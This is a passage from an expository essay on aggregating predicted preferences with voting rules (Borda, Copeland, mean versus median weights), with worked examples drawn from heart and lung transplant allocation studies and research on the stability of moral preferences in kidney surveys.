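By Theorem 1, if the average Borda scores of two alternatives differ by enough, Borda ranks them in the same order on the predicted votes as on the true ones with probability at least 1 − ε^n, where n is the number of voters and ε can be as small as one likes. The required gap is larger for smaller ε and for larger κ, but it doesn't depend on the number of alternatives.

The proof relies on the Mallows model rarely moving an alternative far. The chance that one prediction puts an alternative s or more places too low is at most φ^s / (1 − φ), which shrinks quickly as s grows. For the average score to fall by s, the n predictions must together lower the alternative by at least ns places. Kahng and colleagues counted the ways of dividing those places among the voters and multiplied by a bound on the probability of each. When s is large enough, the product is tiny. Two alternatives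 can swap order only if the higher average score falls by at least half the gap between them or the lower one rises by that much, and both are improbable.

The guarantee is conservative: with a φ of 0.71, the bound in the proof becomes useful only when the average scores are about 35 places apart. Among hundreds of food pantries, the bound could distinguish strong candidates from weak ones, but not two pantries near the top of the list. Much smaller leads can be safe in practice. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) reports experiments with 100 voters and 10 candidates in which Borda winners with a lead of more than 50 points, or half a place per voter, withstood random changes to the votes very well.

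Theorem 2 covers voting rules, such as Copeland's, that must return the ranking formed by pairwise majority preferences whenever those preferences contain no cycle. For any φ between 0 and 1 and any number of alternatives above two, Kahng and colleagues constructed an electorate in which every majority has a margin proportional to the number of voters. With enough voters, the predicted votes still almost certainly give a different ranking from the true votes.

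In this construction, slightly more than half of the voters rank x first and y second, and the rest rank y first and x last. Predictions for the first group often swap x and y, because the two are adjacent in the ranking. Predictions for the second group seldom do, because x would have to move past every other alternative. As a result, x loses more votes than it gains from the errors and no longer has a majority.

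### Fifty-four voters against 46

As a small example, suppose 54 voters rank three alternatives x, y, z and 46 rank them y, z, x. If φ is 0.15, a predicted vote orders two alternatives correctly 87 percent of the time when they are adjacent in the voter's true ranking, and 96 percent of the time when they are the voter's first and last. The average over the three pairs is 90 percent.

A model of one of the 54 puts x above y with probability 0.870. A model of one of the 46 does so by mistake with probability 0.036. The expected number of predicted votes for x over y is then

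54 × 0.870 + 46 × 0.036 = 48.6.

| | True votes | Predicted votes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer x to y | 54 | 48.6 |
| Borda points for x | 108 | 107 |
| Borda points for y | 146 | 138 |
| Borda points for z | 46 | 55 |

Copeland's rule picks x on the true votes and usually y on the predicted ones. With 100 voters, the predicted votes reverse the majority between x and y in about 62 percent of cases and produce a tie in another 13 percent. With 10,000 voters in the same proportions, a reversal is practically certain, so recruiting more people makes the problem worse.

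Borda picks y both times. With three alternatives, the errors reduce the expected value of a first place from 2 points to 1.83, leave a second place at 1, and raise a last place from 0 to 0.17. Every total therefore moves about 17 percent of the way toward the average of 100, so the expected order cannot change. With four alternatives, the advantage of a first place over the average shrinks by 12 percent and that of a second place by only 7 percent. A narrow Borda lead can therefore reverse too, which is why Theorem 1 requires a gap.

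The margins in Theorem 2 are large as numbers of votes but can be modest as shares of the electorate. In this example, the predicted votes preserve the majority on average if more than about 56 percent of voters prefer x to y. A majority is more likely to be lost when there is more noise or there are more alternatives. If φ is 0.71 and the minority ranks x last among 40 alternatives, even an 85 percent majority for x over y would usually disappear in a large electorate.

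### Simulated elections

Kahng and colleagues also simulated elections with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. They drew true rankings, repeatedly added Mallows noise to them, and recorded how often Borda reversed each pair of alternatives. When the voters broadly agreed, Borda reversed no pairs at a φ of 0.3 or below, and at 0.4 it reversed even the pairs with the closest average scores less than 1 percent of the time. When 30 percent of the voters came from a camp with the opposite ranking, it reversed the closest pairs well over 10 percent of the time at a φ of 0.4. In every setting, the error rate fell quickly as the gap in average scores grew.

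They ran these simulations only for Borda, so the results cannot show that it does better than Copeland. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rules, along with plurality, under the same kind of noise in elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates. It measures how much noise it took before the original winner lost more than half the time. Copeland's winners tended to withstand the most noise, followed by Borda's and then plurality's. A designer who expects ordinary elections, and not ones built to cause trouble, therefore has little reason to avoid Copeland out of concern about wrongly predicted votes.

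Copeland does worse with another kind of error. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, simulated three-candidate elections in which voters ranked the candidates at random, then replaced about 1 percent of the ballots with new random ballots. The winner changed in 11.7 percent of elections under Copeland and 6.6 percent under both Borda and plurality. Random voters produce very close elections, and replacing a whole ballot is a more drastic error than swapping two neighbors. So how the rules compare depends on the electorate and the kind of mistakes the models make, and a designer would need to measure both.

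### Each rule compared with itself

Kahng and colleagues' test compares a rule's result on predicted votes with its result on true votes. In the example, Borda passes because it picks y both times. This doesn't help someone who thinks x should win because most people prefer it to each rival, since Borda would pick y even if every prediction were perfect. Either rule is acceptable here to someone who thinks y should win because nobody ranks it last, since the prediction errors usually make Copeland pick y too.

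A rule can be stable and have no other merit. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) gives the example of a rule that ignores the votes and always declares the first candidate the winner. Heilman notes that, with two candidates, electing the loser of the majority vote is exactly as stable as electing the winner. Likewise, a rule that ranked alternatives from fewest Borda points to most would do as well under Theorem 1 as Borda does.

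In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address this problem by first setting basic requirements, such as treating all alternatives alike. Among the rules that meet them, they choose the one whose results agree most between two randomly split groups of voters. But Borda and Copeland both treat all alternatives alike and all voters alike, so these requirements don't settle whether x or y should win.

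Stability can even be a disadvantage in a voting rule. Boehmer and colleagues consider an electorate split almost evenly between one ranking and its exact reverse, where a few extra voters on one side decide the result. They think the winner of such an election should be fragile, and they see the fragility of Borda and Copeland winners in this case as an advantage of those rules.

Theorem 1 also doesn't show that Borda is more robust to prediction errors than other rules that award points by position. Kahng and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to any rule that gives fewer points for each lower place. The number of points for first place should depend on how much to favor people's top choices over compromises.

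Theorem 2 would not have forced the Pittsburgh designers to give up majority rule if they had believed in it. They could have collected more answers to make the models more accurate. With many voters and a known φ, they could also have corrected for the errors, because each true ranking produces its own pattern of mistakes. In the example, someone who knew that φ was 0.15 could recover the original 54 to 46 split from the predicted rankings of a large electorate. Choosing the Borda rule because it is less sensitive to errors settles the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet on grounds that neither of them was arguing about.

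### When the models make the same mistakes

Both theorems assume that errors in different voters' models are independent. The proof of Theorem 1 needs this assumption to multiply the voters' error probabilities together. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) calls this a strong assumption that is difficult to relax and that related work also relies on. For the older approach, which assumes one correct outcome, Conitzer showed that without independence every voting rule gives the best estimate of that outcome under some model of the errors.

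In the example of the 54 and the 46 voters, suppose a single draw from the Mallows model decides the predictions for all 54 and another draw decides those for all 46. The models within each group then always make the same mistakes, though each model is still right 90 percent of the time.

| | Majority still puts x above y | Borda still puts y above x |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 25% | over 99.9% |
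| Errors shared within each group | 87% | 69% |

With shared errors, majority rule is more stable than Borda. The 54 voters decide the majority between x and y, and their models put x above y in 87 percent of draws. Under Borda, y's lead depends on the 46 models ranking y two places above x. In 22 percent of draws, those models all rank y only one place above x, and x overtakes y unless the other group's models err in y's favor.

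Real errors probably lie between these extremes. The learned models in Pittsburgh all used the same eight features and a linear score, so a fact missing from the features, or a preference for medium-sized organizations, could mislead many of them in the same way. Adding voters doesn't remove such errors. Li and Hai (2026) showed in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that shared errors keep the error rate of a majority vote above zero however large the committee is. The same problem arises when language models stand in for voters.

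Kahng and colleagues also use the same φ for everyone, whereas the accuracy of the learned models in Pittsburgh ranged from 56 to 94 percent. Errors pull a voter's expected Borda points toward the average, so people whose models are less accurate have less influence. If the models predicted the 54 voters with 90 percent accuracy and the 46 with 70 percent, the expected Borda scores would be 125 for x and 120 for y, and Borda would tend to reverse the outcome as well. Theorem 1 still holds if φ describes the least accurate model, but it then requires a larger gap. The usual remedy for inaccurate models is more data, which would have to be collected first from the people whom the system predicts worst.

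### How much utility a rule can lose

Voting rules can also be judged by how well off their choices leave people. The *utilitarian distortion* of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any alternative offers to the average utility of the alternative the rule picks. A rule with a distortion of 5 always picks an alternative that offers at least a fifth of the highest available average utility. Unlike the test by Kahng and colleagues, this measure applies the same standard to every rule.

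Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, so the loss in total utility can be very large. Suppose 51 voters value x at 0.01 and y at 0, while 49 value y at 1 and x at 0. Even if everyone votes without error, x wins by 51 to 49, although y offers about 96 times as much total utility.

Some randomness in people's choices can improve the result. Suppose voters follow a Plackett–Luce model in which a number λ multiplies every utility, so a higher λ makes choices more consistent. If λ is 5, the 51 nearly indifferent voters choose x only about 51 percent of the time, while the other 49 choose y more than 99 percent of the time. The votes of the nearly indifferent group largely cancel out, so x receives about 26 votes on average and y wins easily.

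Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this effect to prove that Borda's distortion is at most proportional to λ². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the limit to

λ(1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

and proved the same limit for Copeland. It applies to large electorates whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, whatever the number of alternatives. When λ is large, neither rule can do much better than this in the worst case.

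The table below also includes *maximal lotteries*, which picks the winner at random, with probabilities set so that the result gets, on average, at least half the votes against any rival. Gölz and colleagues proved that its limit is half as high, and that no rule that seldom elects an alternative that loses to every other can guarantee better.

| Rule, with λ = 5 | Share of the best average utility in the worst case |
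|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | 39% |
| Borda | at least 20% |
| Copeland | at least 20% |
| Plurality, with 150 or more alternatives | less than 2% |

These bounds support Borda against plurality but not against Copeland. They also don't favor y in the example with the 54 and 46 voters. On the true votes, maximal lotteries would choose x with certainty, because x beats both rivals by majority. The rankings alone don't determine which alternative offers more utility. Suppose every voter values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. If the 54 value y at 0.9, y's total is 94.6 and x's is 54. If they value y at 0.1, y's total is 51.4 and x is better.

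Alipour and Goyal conclude that neither Borda nor Copeland dominates the other, and they point out a weakness in distortion as a measure. Voters in the model respond to differences in utility, but distortion is a ratio. If everyone values one alternative at 0.01 and another at 0.0001, the second is a hundred times worse and still gets nearly half the votes. Distortion also treats one person's utility of 1 as equal to another's, as averaging does.

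These bounds are also hard to apply to systems like the one in Pittsburgh. They rely on noise in the votes themselves, but a model that ranks alternatives by their fitted scores leaves out the person's own randomness. Even if the models of the 51 and the 49 were perfect, ranking x and y by score would again make x win by 51 to 49, and the limits on how much Borda and Copeland can lose would no longer hold. A system could restore the noise by drawing each ranking at random from the person's model, as Noothigattu and colleagues did when they tested the Moral Machine average against a vote. The strength of the preferences would then affect the result to the extent that the fitted model had captured it.

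## Heart transplants: a 2026 study that averages community weights

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, averaged 26 people's weights and searched for a policy for allocating donor hearts that scores well under the average. This is parameter averaging, as in the Moral Machine system, so it needs no voting rule such as Borda or Copeland. Participants judged which of two national policies had the better results, whereas those in the kidney survey judged which of two patients should get a kidney.

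### Judging policies by their results

Each question described two imaginary policies by six outcomes:

- the years of life each donor heart adds, compared with leaving its recipient on the waiting list
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive their first year on the list
- the share of patients who get a heart within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities
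- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, because they have blood type O or antibodies that rule out more than half of donors
- the average distance a heart travels, where less is better

In one question, policy B added 10.4 years per heart, compared with 9.7 for policy A, and prevented 692 deaths a year on the waiting list. But it meant 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from distressed communities. Participants could choose A, choose B or say the two were too close to call.

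Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking about individual patients confuses means with ends. Someone who says the sicker patient should come first may really want fewer people to die waiting. Whether that rule reduces deaths is a factual question, and a simulation is a better way to answer it than a survey.

The drawback is that totals don't show which patients lose out. A policy that adds many years of life per heart tends to pass over patients who are not expected to live long after the operation, and these are often older people. The kidney survey asked directly whether age should count, but a participant in the heart study could put a high weight on years of life without considering that a 65-year-old might go without a heart as a result.

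### Choosing the next question

Each person's model is a linear utility with six nonnegative weights. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that without some restriction of this kind, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome could grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

The computer chose each question based on the participant's earlier answers, whereas the Pittsburgh food study generated its pairs at random. Suppose there were only two outcomes, with weights w and 1 − w. At first w could be anything from 0 to 1, so the computer offers two policies that a person with w = 0.5 would find equally good. If the participant picks the one that does better on the first outcome, w must be above 0.5. The next question might then offer two policies that a person with w = 0.75 would find equally good, such as one that is 0.1 better than the other on the first outcome but 0.3 worse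 on the second. Each answer removes about half of the remaining range.

With six outcomes, the computer tracks a region of possible weights instead of a range. It balances each question at a central point of the region, along the direction in which the weights are most uncertain. If 30 questions do not narrow the region enough, it switches to a slower method with a guaranteed limit on the expected number of questions. This method starts with millions of possible policies, asks the participant to rank a small sample, and discards every policy that the ranking rules out as the favorite. The last policy left gives the weights, because all the policies are lists of six numbers with the same Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the highest-scoring list of a given length is proportional to the weights.

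In simulations with made-up weights, this procedure usually needed fewer than 50 questions to determine the weights, while 250 random questions were not enough. Real participants answered 40 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74.

### The 26 people who finished

Zilberstein and colleagues circulated the survey in academic communities. Of the 26 people who completed it, 14 had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. Another 22 people quit after an average of eight questions, and the researchers excluded their answers. People who found the trade-offs confusing or objectionable were probably more likely to quit, so the results may leave out their views.

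Zilberstein and colleagues call the result "community-aligned" and note that the number of participants, 26, is comparable to the number of large heart transplant centers in the country. But the participants did not represent those centers, and the paper does not report whether any of them were patients, donors' relatives or surgeons, so the study is best read as a test of the method.

Each participant answered ten more randomly chosen questions to test the fitted models. The models correctly predicted 76 percent of these answers, or 80 percent excluding "too close to call" answers. The 80 percent figure rises to 94 percent if wrong predictions are not counted as errors when the model scored the two policies within 0.1 of each other. That allowance is generous, because the best policy in the study scored only 0.13 higher than the existing US policy.

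Half of the participants had explained some of their choices in writing, so Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether language models could use the explanations to make better predictions. They gave three language models each person's earlier answers and comments, and in some versions the fitted weights as well. The linear model got 107 of the 130 test answers right. The best language model got 103 with the weights and 95 without them. The four-answer difference could easily be chance, and at least two of the three language models were small, but these results show no sign that the explanations could add much to the linear model.

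### The average weights and the spread behind them

Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each participant's weights to add up to 1:

| Outcome | Range of the scale | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year waitlist survival | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
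| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average distance | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A weight measures the importance of moving from one end of a scale to the other, so it depends on the scale's length. One extra year of life per donor is worth 0.37/17, or about 0.022, and one percentage point of waitlist survival is worth 0.28/50, or about 0.0056. The average participant would therefore trade one extra year of life per donor for about four percentage points of waitlist survival. If the scale for life years had been half as long, the weight on life years would have been smaller, even with everyone's opinions unchanged.

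The participants disagreed a good deal. For hard-to-match patients, the standard deviation of the weights is larger than the mean. If nobody had given these patients a weight above 0.3, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.14, so at least one person gave them more than three times the average weight. Most of the others must have given them little weight. With only 26 participants, the order of the three middle weights (0.12, 0.10 and 0.09) could also be due to chance in who took part.

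### Searching for a policy

The existing US policy sorts adult patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, and ranks the patients within a tier by waiting time. Zilberstein and colleagues used a simulator built on historical records to look for a better policy. They computed the allocation for January to March 2019 that would have been best under the average weights, given full knowledge of which patients and hearts would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge. When a heart arrives, the new policy scores each compatible patient by adding the network's correction for the other five outcomes to the predicted gain in life years, and offers the heart to the patient with the highest score.

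They tested the policy on April to December 2019, alongside a greedy policy that always picks the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years:

| | Existing policy | Greedy | Optimized | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life added per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year waitlist survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
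| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

About nine-tenths of the improvement over the existing policy comes from life years. These are predicted, and the same kind of statistical model appears both to help choose patients and to evaluate the result, so part of the gain may come from patients whose prospects the model overestimates. Waitlist survival has the second-largest weight but hardly affects the comparison, because all four policies do about equally well on it.

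Zilberstein and colleagues report that the optimized policy achieves 95 percent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, and the existing policy 66 percent. (Their abstract gives 54 percent for the existing policy, which does not fit the utilities in the table.) These percentages depend on where the scales start. Here, a survival rate of 50 percent counts as zero. If a survival rate of 0 percent counted as zero instead, and each percentage point counted as much as before, the optimized policy would still score higher, with 97 percent against 79 percent for the existing policy.

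The choice to average the weights hardly affects the comparison with the existing policy. The optimized policy is better on every outcome except distance. A person could prefer the existing policy only if they gave distance at least 2.7 times as much weight as life years, and the average participant gave it about a ninth as much. Almost any way of combining the 26 models would therefore favor the optimized policy. Different combined weights might have led the search to a different new policy, but Zilberstein and colleagues optimized only for the mean, so the size of that effect is unknown.

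### Two reasons for taking the mean

Zilberstein and colleagues give two reasons for their choice, one of which is accuracy. The procedure aims to find each person's weights to within an error of 0.05, and if it succeeds for everyone, the mean of the estimates is within 0.05 of the mean of the true weights. This is correct if people answer consistently and have linear preferences, but the models' mistakes on the test questions suggest that people only roughly met these conditions. The median has a similar guarantee, since if every estimate of a weight is off by at most 0.05, the median estimate is within 0.05 of the true median. The median's errors on the six weights could add up to more than the mean's guarantee allows, but the median is less affected if the procedure gets a few people badly wrong.

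The other reason is that, with linear utilities, optimizing for the mean weights maximizes the participants' total utility, or welfare. But the participants were not the ones waiting for hearts, so "welfare" here means the average approval of 26 people, not the well-being of patients.

The total also depends on how the researchers scale each person's weights. In their proof, each person's weights have a Euclidean length of 1. Someone who cares equally about all six outcomes then has weights of 0.41 each, which add up to 2.45, while someone who cares about only one outcome has a total of 1. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 removes this difference. Zilberstein and colleagues mention both options, and either one keeps very consistent respondents from dominating the average, as the normalization in Pittsburgh did.

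Their appendix also mentions fairness-aware and strategy-proof rules as alternatives to the mean, but they did not test any.

### When the mean and the median disagree

A simple alternative is to take the median of each weight and rescale the medians to add up to 1. Suppose three people judge two policies on three outcomes. On scales from 0 to 1, policy A scores 0.7 on life years, 0.5 on waitlist survival and 0.4 on access for disadvantaged patients. Policy B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7.

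| | Life years | Waitlist survival | Access | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.595 | 0.510 |
| Person 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| Person 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.440 | 0.660 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.545 | 0.563 |
| Median, rescaled | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.595 | 0.521 |

The mean favors B because the third person prefers it by a wide margin. The median favors A, as do two of the three people. If the third person had given access a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.80, the median weight for access would be the same before rescaling, so exaggerating is less useful under the median than under the mean.

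In the heart study, a few people with high weights seem to have pulled up the mean weight for hard-to-match patients, so the median was probably below the mean of 0.10. If so, using medians would have given these patients less priority.

But using the median weights can also lead to a policy that everyone likes less than the alternative. Suppose three people each put a weight of 0.4 on life years and 0.6 on a different second cause, either distressed communities, hard-to-match patients, or short waits. Two of the three people give each second cause no weight, so its median weight is zero and only life years count. If one policy scores 0.5 on all four outcomes and another scores 0.6 on life years and 0.4 on the rest, all three people prefer the first, by 0.50 to 0.48, but the second wins under the median weights. This can't happen with the mean weights, because they give each policy the average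 of its three individual scores, and a policy that all three people score lower has a lower average. This seems a better argument for the mean than the one about accuracy, although the mean has its own problems with minorities.

### How the US lung score got its weights

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules for allocating organs, has used a public exercise of this kind for lungs. Since March 2023 it has ranked lung patients by a weighted sum of features such as urgency, expected survival after transplant, age under 18 and distance from the donor. It has been considering a similar score for hearts.

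*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how the network's lung committee arrived at the weights. In 2020, 196 people compared the features two at a time and rated how much more important one was than the other. They were judging what should count in a patient's favor, the kind of question Zilberstein and colleagues object to.

According to the minutes of an October 15 meeting (OPTN, 2020), 44 percent of the respondents worked at transplant hospitals and 31 percent were patients, relatives or donors. Many in that second group lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. OPTN staff considered informed answers more important than a large sample.

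The committee members did the exercise too, and analysts worked out which weights the old rules implied:

| | Old rules | Community | Committee | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and other efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 15% |
| Patient under 18 | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% | 18.9% |

At the next meeting, staff translated the ratings into trade-offs. According to the minutes (OPTN, 2020), the old rules treated one day less of expected survival on the waiting list as equivalent to being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. The community's ratings implied 27 nautical miles, and the committee's own implied 47. One member found these figures unsettling and would have answered differently after seeing them. Staff replied that the committee was "not locked into using those numbers." The member's reaction supports the case for showing people consequences,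 as the heart study did.

The committee debated the comparisons and polled its members again, then commissioned simulations of ten sets of weights, two of them based closely on the community's ratings. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also calculated how much each goal would gain from more weight. They found, for example, that raising the priority for children above 30 percent would achieve nothing further. The committee then chose its own weights, rather than simply adopting the community's, and proposed them to the network's board in December 2021. The polls of its members were not binding either. Ten of 15 members had wanted to drop the priority for people who had once donated an organ, but the final score gives it 5 percent.

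The community and the committee already agreed that distance should count for much less, so the public ratings may not have changed that weight. They differed more on urgency and survival after the transplant. The committee's ratings favored urgency by about three to one, the community rated the two about equally, and the final score gives each 25 percent. But the committee had also switched from one-year to five-year survival, partly because of comments from participants in the exercise. Several members had said they would rate long-term survival differently, so the new measure may explain the shift toward survival just as well as the community's ratings do.

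In November 2025, the board changed the weights on its own, using an emergency procedure to raise the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15 percent and cut all the others in proportion, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). More lungs were going to patients out of the official order, and the board hoped that shorter distances would simplify the process. Three days before the decision, the lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the points, according to minutes quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group. The public could comment only after the decision. In July 2026, several people responding to the update asked the board to restore the old weights, and an organ procurement organization in Florida asked it to explain why it had departed from the committee's advice. The new weights took effect in May 2026 and expire after 12 months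 unless the board makes them permanent.

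## Repeated kidney questions: is there a stable preference to model?

The systems described so far assume that each participant has a preference for the model to capture. In the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, the majority chose the 30-year-old by only 13 votes on the pair where Borda and the majority disagreed. If seven people who chose the 30-year-old had answered differently a week later, the majority would have switched. The researchers asked each question only once, so they could not tell how likely that was.

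In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

### Ten sessions in two weeks

In the larger of their two studies, each session contained 60 pairs of imaginary patients. The patients differed in the years of life a transplant would add, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers varied the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions to make repeats harder to recognize. The results cover only the 52 people, out of 82 recruited, who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions.

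Three of the six repeated pairs were easy, and over 99 percent of the answers favored the same patient. The other three divided the participants:

| Patient A | Patient B | Answers for A | Average stability | Average time, usual answer | Average time, unusual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 25 years, 2 dependents, waited 5 years | Gains 20 years, 1 dependent, waited 7 years | 63% | 86% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
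| Gains 10 years, 1 dependent, waited 5 years | Gains 20 years, no dependents, waited 3 years | 53% | 86% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Gains 5 years, no dependents, waited 7 years | Gains 10 years, 2 dependents, waited 3 years | 72% | 88% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

Stability is the share of a person's answers to a pair that match their more frequent choice. Participants went against their usual choice about 13 percent of the time on the three hard pairs and less than 1 percent on the easy ones. In the smaller study, which had 19 people and fewer features, participants did so 5 to 10 percent of the time on the harder pairs.

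A stability of 86 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the lowest possible score is 50 percent. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would score about 59 percent on average. Given how much the participants varied, a person who answered the same hard pair twice would give different answers about one time in five. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to each of the six pairs.

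The best explanation for the unstable answers is that people waver on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a linear model to each person's answers and computed how far apart the two patients' scores were. On the hard pairs, people with a larger gap between the scores gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). Haste does not seem to be the cause, since people took longer over their unusual answers. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the wavering either, since stability was 99 percent on one of the easy pairs even though the patients differed in all five features.

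A random utility model predicts this pattern even for someone whose weights never change. The noise can reverse a small difference between scores but seldom a large one. So these results are compatible with a stable preference that people express imperfectly.

### The highest accuracy a model can reach

If a person chooses patient A in 86 percent of repetitions, a model can be right at most 86 percent of the time, by always predicting A. The highest possible accuracy on a whole test is therefore the average stability of its questions. This maximum is about 87 percent for the hard repeated pairs, 99 percent for the easy ones and 93 percent for all six together.

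The learned models in Pittsburgh predicted 83 percent of the test answers correctly on average. If people answer the same question differently when asked again, that limits how accurate any model can be. Without repeated questions, we can't tell how much of the remaining 17 percent came from poor models and how much from people who would have changed their answers.

A model can also represent a person better than its measured accuracy suggests. Let a be the probability that the model predicts the person's usual choice, and s the probability that the person makes that choice. The measured accuracy is then

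as + (1 − a)(1 − s),

because the model also gets credit when it and the person both depart from the usual choice. The models that Boerstler and colleagues fitted were right about 90 percent of the time. If s is 0.93, a must be about 0.97. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that the model's errors and the person's wavering are unrelated, when both probably concentrate on close calls.

Close calls are also the most useful for learning a person's exact weights, because many different weights would produce the same answer to an easy question. The heart transplant study therefore asked nearly balanced questions. But people are most likely to reverse their answers to these questions on another day, and a single such answer can rule out the weights that describe the person best. Letting participants say that a pair was too close to call reduced this risk.

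The ceiling applies only to models that always predict the same answer to the same question. Someone who chose A ten times in the first week and B ten times in the second has a stability of 50 percent, but a model that accounted for the change could predict every answer correctly.

### A change of mind or noise

To look for such changes, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs. As a benchmark, the researchers also fitted models to answers generated by a fixed rule. These models agreed on 89 percent of pairs and disagreed on the rest because each was fitted to only 60 answers.

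Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80 and 89 percent as evidence that people changed how they decided. But noise could also produce it, because a person with fixed weights who sometimes wavers gives the computer worse data than a perfectly consistent rule does. Noise also affects the comparison between people. The researchers fitted the models for that comparison to all of a person's sessions, which made them less noisy than the single-session models. This difference complicates the finding that models of different people agreed on 73 percent of pairs, which makes people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

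Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied the question with a larger group in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions and analyzed the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three. Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, now described by eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. Depending on the pair, people went against their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time on average.

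Noise should reduce agreement between two sessions equally whether they are two days or a week apart, while gradual changes of mind should make sessions further apart agree less. The fitted models did agree less as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12.

The researchers then divided the participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models:

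| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from session to session | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few features at first, and on fewer later |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Relied on more features at first, and on fewer later |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many features, with shifting weights |

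People in the third row look like noisy voters with a fixed view, and those in the second look more like people whose view is developing. The fourth row, the largest, is hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues report that this group's weights moved further and further over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But their measure adds up the changes between consecutive sessions, so it would increase even if the weights only fluctuated around a fixed value.

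Prediction errors provide better evidence of change. For people in the fourth row, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate the more questions they had answered since then. Constant noise would not cause this, but growing carelessness could, and these people also answered faster than those in the third row. One kind of personal model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for people in the fourth row than for those in the first, so a system that uses such models represents some of its voters much less accurately than others.

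### Whether the earlier or the later view should vote

Suppose a participant chooses patient A in all four answers from the first two sessions, then B in five of the six answers from the next three. The ten answers are split evenly between A and B, but the six most recent favor B.

In a virtual democracy, a model is supposed to vote as the person it represents would vote now, which favors using the person's later view. Elections also count a voter's current choice regardless of how the voter arrived at it.

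But the later answers may be worse, and the choices alone don't show whether they are. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who rely on fewer features over time might be tired and taking shortcuts. If so, a designer could reasonably prefer their earlier answers. Or they might have started without a settled view and worked out what matters to them, in which case the later answers deserve more weight.

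Interviews can reveal the reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about which facts should matter in allocating kidneys, then asked them to think aloud while judging three pairs of patients. Four changed their minds during the interview about how a fact should count. One first said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant.

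That seems a good reason to count the later view, because the participant had noticed something relevant. If the person cannot explain the switch, there is little reason to prefer either answer. The practical solution is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, much as participants in Pittsburgh inspected their models before the models voted. If that is impossible, averaging over several sessions is safer than relying on the latest one, unless there is evidence of a lasting change.

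Neither repeated survey lasted as long as a model might remain in use. Participants who finished all five sessions of the second survey took a little over eight days on average, whereas a food charity or hospital might use the same models for years.

### Whether a weighted sum describes how people decide

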